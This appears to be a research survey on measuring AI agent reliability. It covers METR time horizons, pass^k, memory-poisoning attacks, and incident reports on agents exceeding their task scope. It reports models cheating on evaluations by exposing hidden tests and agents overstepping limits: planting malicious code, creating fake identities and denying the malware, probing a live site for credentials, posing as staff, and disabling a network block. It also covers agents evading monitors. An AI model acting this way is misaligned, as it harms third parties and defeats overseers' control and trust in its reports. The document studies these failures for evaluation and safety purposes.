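Attackers may also be able to add entries to the agent's memory without planting anything on a web page. Chu's survey of 116 papers up to April 2026 describes an attack called MINJA, which uses only ordinary queries to the agent and got its entries into memory 98.2% of the time. That figure doesn't measure how often the stored entries later caused harm.

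In her survey, Chu found no benchmark for attacks that persist from one session to another. AgentLAB's memory test appears to be one, and it came out two months before her search ended, so the gap is probably a little smaller than she reported. Still, most injection tests begin and end within a single run, so they would miss this kind of attack. Investigators could also miss it if they reran the harmful session without its web pages and emails but left the saved note in memory.

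## Benchmarks: how reliably agents finish long tasks

Researchers mostly use benchmarks to measure how well agents do ordinary work, with no attacker involved. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking each attempt, and the rule is usually a program that inspects what the agent produced. For long tasks, the most cited result is METR's time horizon, which supplied the data for Ord's and Zhao's arguments about hazard rates. METR estimates the time horizon from a fitted curve rather than measuring it directly, and some of the disagreement about agent reliability is about that curve.

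### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR first pays people to do its tasks against the clock. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times. METR then runs the agent on each task about six times and marks every run as a pass or a fail. In a post on its modelling choices, METR (2026) gives the curve that it fits to the results, which is equivalent to

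$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $t$ is the length of the task, and the fit produces values of $h$ and $\beta$ for each model. When $t = h$ the probability is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The slope $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon for any other probability $s$ is

$$T_s = h\left(\frac{1}{s} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad T_{80} = h\left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

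The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon when $\beta = 1$, and a tenth when $\beta = 0.6$. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ greatly in the length of task they finish 80% of the time.

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long it can work alone. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person would. The people METR times have little or no background in the project, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of a new hire's work than of an experienced colleague's. Repetition doesn't make a task longer either, so METR would treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

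### From minutes to hours, with widening intervals

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
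| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 5.3 to 66 h |

All the rows except the last come from January 2026, when METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. The value for Opus 4.6 is from March, and its interval comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR. In the January data, the horizon of the leading models doubled every 131 days from 2023 onwards and every 89 days from 2024 onwards.

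On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, which had penalized steep slopes and so made every curve a little too flat. This had made 50% horizons too long for strong models, and the correction shortened recent ones by up to 20%. The January figure for Opus 4.5 is therefore probably somewhat high. The penalty had also made 80% horizons too short for nearly all models.

A 20% correction is small compared with the intervals, which are wide because the suite has few tasks that the best models fail. Only 31 of the 228 tasks should take a person eight hours or more, METR had usable human times for only five of those, and none is longer than 30 hours. A few tasks can therefore change the result a lot. When METR left out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 h 59 min to 7 h 11 min, almost entirely because this removed a few AI research tasks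 on which the model had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them.

In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that the series on these tasks ended with that addition. METR's next update came in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones.

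The human times are also uncertain, because METR had no valid ones for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. ErnestScribbler (2026), a LessWrong contributor, reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to see how much this matters. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The growth rate is therefore much more certain than any single horizon, since stretching every task time by the same factor shifts all the models' horizons together.

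Nguyen and Fithian question METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it. When they estimated the relationship from the data instead, difficulty barely increased between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

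A model's time horizon can also depend on the harness it runs in. When METR moved the original tasks from its own software to a different system, Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimated horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes and o3's fell from 94 to 78. METR attributes most such changes to chance, but o3's lower success rate on the new system was statistically significant.

### Why the 80% horizon is so short

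Ord's half-life model implied that an agent facing the same constant hazard on every task would have an 80% horizon 0.32 times its 50% horizon. METR's original suite provides a direct test of this prediction. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 below are from a forum post by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*.

| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | METR's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 min | 30 min | 20 min |
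| GPT-5 | 137 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 93 min | 27 min |

The prediction is too high each time, and for Opus 4.5 it is more than three times the measured value. The 50% horizon tripled between o3 and Opus 4.5, while the 80% horizon grew by only seven minutes.

The mix of easy and hard tasks that can make a constant hazard look like a falling one can also produce this gap. Suppose that at every length 60% of tasks are easy for the agent, with a half-life of 18 hours, and 40% are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. With $t$ in minutes, the average success rate is

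$$0.6 \times 2^{-t/1080} + 0.4 \times 2^{-t/30}.$$

On 28-minute tasks, the agent completes 98% of the easy ones and 52% of the hard ones, or 80% overall. On tasks of 4 h 46 min, it still completes 83% of the easy ones but almost none of the hard ones, or 50% overall. Its 80% and 50% horizons are therefore 28 minutes and 4 h 46 min, very close to those METR reported for Opus 4.5. The horizons are far apart because the agent fails many hard tasks even when they are short, but still completes most easy tasks that are hours long.

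A model with this many adjustable parameters can fit almost any pair of horizons, so the match isn't evidence that Opus 4.5's tasks divide this way. But METR has seen a similar split in GPT-5. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on each of those tasks, it would be expected to succeed in all six runs on fewer than 2% of them.

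Differences in difficulty between tasks can matter more to an operator than either horizon. In the example, the agent's 80% horizon is nearly six hours on easy tasks and under ten minutes on hard ones. An operator who could tell easy tasks from hard ones in advance could judge the agent's reliability far better than from METR's average alone.

Part of the gap comes from the way METR fits its curve. METR was still penalizing steep slopes when it measured these three models. The logistic curve also implies that strong models almost never fail very short tasks. They occasionally do, and those failures flatten the whole fitted curve. When METR altered Opus 4.6's data so that it never failed a task under 15 minutes, its headline 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

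Noise in the human times widens the gap further. When METR adjusted for this noise, four versions of the curve put Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at 0.17 to 0.20 times its 50% horizon, compared with about 0.10 in the standard analysis. The adjusted ratios would close part of the gap but still fall short of 0.32, and METR warns against relying on them because they involve extrapolating to data without noise.

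The 80% horizons in the table also fall between 2 and 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly changes with task length. When the success curve is this flat, a slight shift can move the point where it crosses 80% by many minutes. So the apparent standstill between 20 and 27 minutes is weak evidence too.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the critic Gary Marcus argues that the headline graph, which requires only 50% success, doesn't address reliable performance at all. METR also reports 80% horizons, but not 99% ones, because those would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks would distort the result. Researchers can also study reliability by having an agent repeat the same task.

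Two measures of repeated runs have confusingly similar names. The older one, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, while pass^k is the chance that all $k$ succeed. If an agent completes a task with probability $p$ on each independent run, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k.$$

If an agent succeeds on each independent attempt with probability $p = 0.8$, it has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and a 33% chance of succeeding all five times (pass^5). Pass@5 is useful to a programmer who can generate five solutions and keep one that passes the tests, but a company whose agent handles five refunds in a row needs to know pass^5.

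Benchmarks average these measures over tasks, so they also show where the failures are. For example, one agent might have a 50% chance of completing each task, while another always completes half the tasks and never completes the rest.

| Agent | Average success | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance on every task | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| Always completes half, never the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% |

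A benchmark that reported only average success would rank the two agents equally. The second agent is safer to deploy if someone finds out which tasks it can do. By METR's description, GPT-5 falls between the two. With enough repeats of tasks near its horizon, its pass^k would approach one third and its pass@k two thirds.

The pass^k measure became well known through tau-bench, a 2024 benchmark in which an agent serves simulated airline and retail customers while following company rules. IntuitionLabs' *Long-Running AI Agents* (2026), a consultancy's review of the field, reports that in the original results, agents built on models like GPT-4o completed fewer than half the tasks, and their pass^8 in the retail setting was below 25%. Those models are long out of date, but the benchmark's lasting contribution was to show that an average success rate can hide inconsistency across repeated attempts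 at the same task.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Princeton researchers defined twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and ran 14 models repeatedly on GAIA and tau-bench. According to IntuitionLabs' summary of the work, reliability improved only slightly over about 18 months of model releases, although capability rose.

This seems to conflict with METR's report that 80% horizons have been growing at a similar rate to 50% ones, but the two measure different things. METR's 80% horizon rises whenever the average success rate over all tasks and runs goes up. If a new model succeeds about half the time on many tasks that were previously impossible, the average rises a lot, but results vary more between repeated runs. A company could then hand over more kinds of work and see more of it fail unpredictably.

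*Beyond pass@1*, the study that found average success falling more slowly than $p^t$, tests agents repeatedly on tasks of different lengths. Its 396 tasks cover three kinds of work and are divided into four groups by duration. Ten open models attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, for a total of 23,392 runs. Average success was lower on the long tasks (50.5%) than on the short ones, but it did not fall further on the very long tasks (52.1%).

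The average combines very different patterns. On the study's score for how gracefully performance degrades, software engineering fell from 0.90 on short tasks to 0.44 on very long ones, while document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. One possible reason is that a mistake in code affects whatever the agent builds on it, while a mistake on one page of a document may not affect the next. An operator can't apply a decay rate from one kind of work to another. Because the ranking of the two reversed as tasks got longer, the agent that looks better on short tasks may also be the worse choice for long ones.

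### When cheating raises the score

An agent can also pass a task by cheating, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task disallows, to improve the score. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in its ReAct harness. In some runs, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that exposed information about the secret tests. In another task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

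These count as unintended actions here because the task instructions defined what the agent was allowed to do. They also make the score ambiguous, and METR calculated it in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |
| Leave out | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h |
| Count as successes | over 270 h | not given |

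METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. The upper end of the middle interval is about 16 months of round-the-clock work, but no task in the suite is longer than 30 hours.

A made-up example shows how a few runs can have such a large effect. Suppose an agent attempts ten 16-hour tasks. It solves three and fails three without cheating, and cheats on the other four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those runs are left out and 70% if cheating counts as success. On a METR curve with a slope of 0.6, those rates at 16 hours correspond to 50% horizons of about 4, 16 and 66 hours. A flatter curve would put these estimates even further apart.

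Each rule also rests on a doubtful assumption. Counting cheating as failure assumes the agent couldn't do the task honestly, when it may just have found a quicker route. Counting it as success credits the agent with work it didn't do. Leaving those runs out would be fair if the agent cheated at random, but agents probably cheat more on tasks they find hard. Here the omission also left several informative long tasks with no data. METR's standard rule is the most useful for an operator who wants to know how often the agent will do a job in a permitted way. But it depends on METR catching the cheating with language models, keyword searches and human reviewers, and any exploit they miss is counted as a success.

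METR adds that the harness's prompts and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. The 11.3-hour figure therefore depends partly on how clear the rules were. METR judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model's real ability was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

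GPT-5.6 Sol may not be the only model whose score depends on how exploits are counted. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an article labelled as AI-generated, reports a score of 5.7 hours for GPT-5.4 under the standard rule and 13 hours when exploits count. If those figures are right, the choice of rule changed GPT-5.4's score by a factor of about two, compared with more than 20 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

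### What a completion score leaves out

METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, and a program can score them. METR says that real work is much messier, and that agents did substantially worse when it judged their output as a whole. In its November update, people did some of the scoring. Newsroom America reports that models had to design new evaluations for AI systems, and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

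OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents working alone succeeded at tasks from the company's own research. In October, the success rate was 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, up from 23% and 13% in March. Rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

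Those rates imply a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours, when METR's chart had already passed 12 hours. The gap is larger at 80%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that agents reach 80% success on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, whereas METR's chart gives Claude Mythos Preview four hours. Part of the gap arises because OpenAI's researchers know their own code, and an expert on a project may be up to ten times faster than the outsiders METR times. Naam accepts this but argues that the gap is more than tenfold. His OpenAI figure is rough because it includes his own adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The comparison still suggests that an operator should divide a published horizon by a large number before relying on it.

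Even a perfectly realistic success rate would be a poor measure of side effects. If the invoice agent resets the shared database, the test passes, and a program that checks only the test records a success. Some benchmarks check more. Tau-bench, for example, compares the final state of its simulated database with the correct one, so an unrequested refund counts as a failure. But it detects only changes inside the simulation, and it gives a score of zero both to an agent that issued the refund and to one that did nothing.

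Failed runs can differ greatly in what they leave behind. OSWorld 2.0 tests agents on 108 desktop workflows that take a person a median of 1.6 hours. In IntuitionLabs' table from September 2026, the best agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of them, but its average score with partial credit was 54.8%. If completed workflows earned full credit, the failed ones averaged $(54.8 - 20.6)/79.4$, or about 43%. Partial completion that looks like encouraging progress on a benchmark could mean, in an office, that four workflows in five end with some files moved and some messages sent, and a person has to work out which.

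Pass@k makes agents look especially good in this respect, because the experimenter restores the environment before every attempt and only one attempt has to succeed. If each attempt has a 2% chance of deleting something irreplaceable, the chance of at least one deletion over eight attempts is 15%. Pass@8 would still count the task as solved if any of the eight attempts succeeded.

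## Tests of whether agents stay within the limits of their task

An agent can score well on task completion even if it took actions outside the scope of its task. To measure this overreach, an evaluator must define the task's scope, give the agent access beyond it, and search the record of each run for actions outside it. The extra access is necessary because an agent that can't leave its scope will always appear to respect it. However, that access also makes the test risky for outsiders. The best-documented result came from an accident during a test of hacking skill.

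### Nineteen actions in ten runs

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 it was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks where an agent has to break in and find a hidden string called a flag. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), seven models made 122 runs in total. AISI gave the agents live internet access so they could download tools. To see the most the models could do, it also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that normally block dangerous hacking.

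In a post on outside tests of its models, OpenAI (2026) explains that the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits. The prompt didn't specify how the agents could and couldn't use the internet. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of the runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
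| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 searched the web for terms from the exercise and picked a public software project that it apparently mistook for part of it. It proposed a change containing malicious code, then created fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. When somebody warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it, then posted a supposedly independent review under its second identity, according to a diagram from AISI's technical paper reproduced by software developer Willison (2026). The run lasted more than 34 hours.

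A human maintainer refused the code. AISI found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions, although a few had limited effects. For example, a suspicious outsider opened the malicious code on an isolated machine, and the agent briefly had access to it. AISI says several attempts narrowly failed because people were alert, not because of any technical barrier.

Willison calls the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising", since AISI had left the network open and the filters off. AISI partly agrees, saying it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. But it had not anticipated the extent of the deception, which nobody had asked for.

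Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort, so counting runs gives a better rate than counting actions. By that count, the rate is 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for Sol. Sol's figure comes from one run in 35, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 15%. The runs also weren't independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. One of Sol's two actions relied on a credential that another company's agent had left in the open, so Sol's result depends partly on which other models AISI was testing that week.

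### Three more tests and two opposite rankings

Earlier in July, AISI published a study of cheating in its cyber tests. In these tests, agents look for flags inside simulated environments, and each task has a defined scope and rules. The Decoder reports that all five models in the study used shortcuts, workarounds or forbidden actions. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4.

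GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of those runs but acted outside the cyber range in only one of 35. These figures are compatible because only the first test counts forbidden shortcuts inside a simulated network. Mythos Preview had the lowest cheating rate of the five, yet a later Mythos model was responsible for nearly all the overreach on the live internet. Good behavior in a closed environment may therefore be a poor predictor of how a related model behaves with internet access.

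AISI next tested specifically for supply-chain attacks, in which somebody plants malicious code in software that other people install. On 28 September it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out this kind of unsanctioned activity more often than earlier OpenAI models.

The attacks were simulated, so no real maintainer was at risk. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI describes independent tests in which Astra also created fake identities and sometimes asked for permission, then continued without a human's approval.

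By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation using more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent, Codex, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. In realistic browsing and office settings, it was also significantly less likely to make unauthorised transactions, lose data, take excessive access or get around controls.

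These tests are the closest to everyday work, but OpenAI was evaluating its own product, and an operator can't tell from "half as many" how often to expect trouble. OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating things in its reasoning. If the flags depended partly on that reasoning, some of the improvement could come from less incriminating text rather than better behavior. Six days after publication, OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

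Both rankings could be right, because an agent may stay within the limits of its task in ordinary coding and office work but overstep them when the task is hacking. Skill may also matter, because a more skilled agent with the same tendency to overstep would find more ways to do so, and OpenAI rates Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of hacking capability.

### Why a blocked task produces overreach

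The earlier model of an agent that keeps trying after a block can be extended to show why so much depends on whether the task has a permitted solution. At each attempt, let $v$ be the probability that the agent solves the task by an authorised route, and $w$ the probability that it takes an unintended action that goes through. If neither happens, it gives up with probability $g$ and otherwise tries again. The chance that the run ends in an unintended action is

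$$\frac{w}{1-(1-v-w)(1-g)}.$$

Suppose $w$ is always 0.01. The table compares a task the agent has a 30% chance of solving on each attempt with an impossible task.

| | Gives up after 2% of failed attempts | Never gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable task ($v = 0.3$) | 3.1% | 3.2% |
| Impossible task ($v = 0$) | 34% | 100% |

In all four cases, the agent is equally likely to overstep on each attempt. On a solvable task, it usually succeeds before it does anything wrong, so telling it never to give up makes almost no difference. On an impossible task, an agent given the same instruction will keep trying until it takes an unintended action, unless the harness sets a limit.

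In practice, $w$ probably also rises as the agent runs out of permitted routes, especially in a hacking puzzle. The setter has promised a flag, so when every permitted route fails, the agent has some reason to suspect that the intended route is one it isn't permitted to take.

The July runs partly support this account. In some of them, AISI had misconfigured the prompt, which led the agent to conclude wrongly that no solution existed within the scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models toward more transgressive solutions. But some agents overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly, so impossibility can't be the whole explanation.

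In October 2026, the AI safety research company Trajectory Labs deliberately gave agents built on Google's Gemini 4 Argon an impossible task. It asked them for the official answers to nonexistent problems from FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics run by the research organisation Epoch AI. Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* reports that there were ten invented problems and 80 agents over the whole study. The agents had internet access and a repeated instruction never to stop or give up. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that the safeguards built into the model's programming interface were on.

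On 20 October about 40 of the agents began probing Epoch's live website for administrator credentials and private evaluation logs. Epoch noticed the traffic and set up a channel for the agents to message its staff. Within three hours Epoch had received 36,411 requests at a decoy address and 487 messages, some from agents posing as its employees. The investigation also found an attempt to exploit the site's database and more than 200 attempts to reach the FrontierMath logs.

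Trajectory Labs discovered this from the agents' transcripts, warned Epoch the next morning, and moved the test to a local copy of the site. Some agents got around the restrictions and reached the live site more than once as the researchers added new blocks. From 26 October Epoch agreed to further experiments with internet access, which produced over 65,000 more requests. In a final set of runs with no network connection, the agents tried to disable a fake control that appeared to be blocking the connection, and succeeded in all three complete runs. TecnoAndroid describes one successful use of stolen credentials, which took place on a deliberately vulnerable copy. GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* (2026) reports that Trajectory Labs suspended all its tests on 2 November.

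Epoch has not independently confirmed which models were involved, so the link to Gemini depends on Trajectory Labs' claim. The request counts also can't be compared with AISI's 19 actions, because an automated search could send many requests without the agent making a new decision for each one. With 40 agents working for three hours, 36,411 requests come to about five per agent per minute, a rate that such a search could produce.

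The main reason for caution about the result is that the operator's prompt told the agents never to stop, when a good agent would have reported that the problems didn't exist and stopped. The test therefore put the agents in the bottom right cell of the table, where even a slight inclination to overstep will eventually show. But nobody told them to break into anything or impersonate anyone, and an order to persist does not authorise attacks on a third party. Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that Trajectory Labs accepts that it also made mistakes, including running the first experiment without Epoch's permission.

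Tasks can also be blocked in ordinary work, such as when a token expires, a record is missing, or a test requires something the code can't do. AISI's unsolvable prompts were also a mistake. Giving an agent an impossible task is a reasonable way to find out what it does when it is blocked. To estimate how often it would do this in everyday work, an operator would also need to know how many everyday tasks are impossible.

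### Rates measured with the filters off

The rates from AISI's runs on the live internet are for models without some of the protections that customers get. Evaluators have good reason to remove these protections, because if a filter stops every attempt, the results won't show whether the model was likely to try, which matters if the filter fails.

Anthropic (2026) assessed incidents in which its models attacked real systems during badly configured hacking tests, and checked whether its filters would have stopped the three incidents it studied in depth. The cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a publicly released model, would have blocked all three, and the filters that screen an agent's actions in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two. Anthropic was testing its own products and already knew what to look for.

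Customers also give agents different work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one customer task in 1,000 leaves the agent blocked, that the agent oversteps in 20% of those, and that filters stop nine in ten of the attempts. The rate per task is then

$$0.001 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.00002,$$

or one in 50,000, although an evaluator who tested only blocked tasks with the filters off would report 20%. A service that handled a million tasks a day would still see 20 such actions daily.

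Filters for hacking may do little to prevent overreach that doesn't look like hacking. Engineers routinely run the command that resets the shared database for legitimate reasons, so a cyber classifier probably wouldn't block it. Agents may take actions of that kind about as often in a product as in tests with the filters off. Trajectory Labs also got its result with the standard safeguards on, so attempts on a real site can happen without removing the filters.

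### When the agent takes the setting for a simulation

AISI could not determine when the Mythos 5 agent understood that it was acting on real people, or to what extent it thought it was in a fictional test. If an agent attacks only because it thinks nothing is real, a simulated test will overstate how often it would attack real targets.

Anthropic built a simulated hacking task whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The newer models took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the figures to the real world.

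Even if the newer models always held back from systems they recognised as real, they could still overstep on a real system they mistook for a simulation. Suppose a model oversteps in 30% of the runs it believes are simulations and never in any others. If it mistakes one real system in ten for a simulation, it will overstep in 3% of its runs on real systems.

Evaluators have made it easy for agents to mistake real systems for part of a test. Irregular, a company that builds hacking tests for AI developers, says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that the invented company name in one exercise matched a real domain. OpenAI reports that one of its models broke into a real website during an Irregular test after taking it for part of the exercise.

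There is some reason to doubt that explanation, because Anthropic first gave a similar one for its own incidents and later withdrew it. Its models had repeatedly written that the internet they could reach was simulated, and in July Anthropic took this as the reason for the attacks. It has since rerun the models from chosen points in the record, changing the evidence about whether the setting was real. Clearer evidence that it was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its behavior changed little. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

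Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the individual tool results without the rest of the run. These copies were much more likely to read the results as signs of a real system than the model had been during the incident. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. The comparison can't show whether the task caused the bias or whether, as in the experiments on drift, the model was staying consistent with what it had already written.

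Two other models in the same incidents behaved differently. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Evaluators would learn more about this model by varying the information about permission in the prompt than by making the simulation more realistic.

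An internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it worked out that its target was real, but in most reruns it carried on. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* (2026) reports a separate case in which, according to Google, Gemini entered three real websites that it took for part of a test and stopped each time. This is encouraging, but the first model's inconsistency shows why Gemini's reliability can't be judged without reruns.

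Recognising the simulation led some agents in Trajectory Labs' test to behave worse. Once they worked out that they were on a harmless copy of Epoch's site, they went looking for the original, because only the original could hold the answers they had been told to find.

Tests can also make an agent look safer than it is, because a model may behave better when it detects signs of a test than it does in real use. OpenAI lists test awareness as a limitation of its alignment results for Astra. It tracks how often the model's written reasoning mentions being graded or monitored, but a model can detect a test without mentioning it. A newer model's lower rate of overreach could therefore reflect better behavior, better recognition of tests, or both.

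The agent's claims about its setting can also affect the count when another model reads the transcripts. Anthropic tried a new monitor on the records of its incidents. It was designed to review runs afterwards for sabotage and extreme recklessness, but it missed the Mythos 5 case because the agent's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated and the harm as therefore not real.

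## Logs and incident registers: how often agents act without permission

Evaluators choose the situations in their tests, so a high rate of overreach there isn't evidence of how often agents overstep in ordinary work. A company with complete logs of ordinary runs can calculate that rate by counting the runs in which an agent acted without permission and dividing by the total. An incident register leaves out runs without incidents, as well as incidents that nobody noticed or reported, so fifty entries could come from a thousand runs or a billion.

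### A million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports shares of a known total: 998,481 tool calls drawn at random from the company's public API, which other companies' agents use to access its models. Claude classified each call based on its content and the instructions and history before it. It classified 80% of calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, 73% as having a human involved in some way, and 0.8% as irreversible.

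Anthropic treats the 73% as an upper bound. When its staff checked the classifications, Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. The classifications may also miss some involvement, because a customer may have people review the agent's work later, outside the API traffic. Human involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks, like editing a line of code, to 67% on the most complex, like writing a compiler.

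If every call in a 300-call run had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the run would contain 2.4 irreversible actions on average, and the chance of at least one would be $1 - 0.992^{300}$, or about 91%. For 100 calls the chance is 55%, and for 500 it is 98%. These figures assume that irreversible actions are spread evenly, which is unlikely. Suppose all runs are equally long, and one in 20 belongs to an agent that answers customers by email, with 16% of its calls irreversible. If no other agent takes irreversible actions, the overall share is still $0.05 \times 0.16$, or 0.8%, but the other 95% of runs contain none.

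Anthropic can't tell which picture is more accurate, because it has no reliable way to link separate API requests into runs. Its sample also overrepresents long runs. If half of all runs had 10 calls and half had 190, 95% of the sampled calls would come from the long ones.

Most irreversible actions are probably intended. Anthropic's example is an email to a customer, which can't be unsent, but the operator may have set up the agent to write it. An unintended action can also be easy to undo. If the invoice agent edits the test to make it pass, the engineer can restore the old version in seconds. None of the three percentages measures whether a call was within the task's scope, and the study gives no figure for how many irreversible calls were unintended. At a hypothetical rate of one in every 1,000 irreversible calls, about 0.24% of 300-call runs would include an unintended one.

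The logs also mix real work with tests. One of the riskiest groups of calls involved planting hidden code to steal access keys, and Anthropic believes many calls of this kind came from security evaluations.

Anthropic can follow whole sessions in its own coding agent, Claude Code. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, 12% of Claude's stops were to ask for missing credentials or access, and 11% were to get approval before acting. An operator would want a blocked agent to stop like this. To measure how reliably Claude does so, Anthropic would also have to count the turns in which Claude met the same obstacles and worked around them.

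### Searching old runs for attacks

A search of old logs revealed the attacks on real companies during Anthropic's hacking tests. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two days later Anthropic began checking whether its own models had done anything similar.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents among 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The incidents took place over six runs, four of which attacked the same organisation. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions, so a register that relied on victims' reports would have missed them.

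In August, while gathering transcripts for an outside investigation by METR, Anthropic came across a set that its first search had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and sub-agents' logs. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

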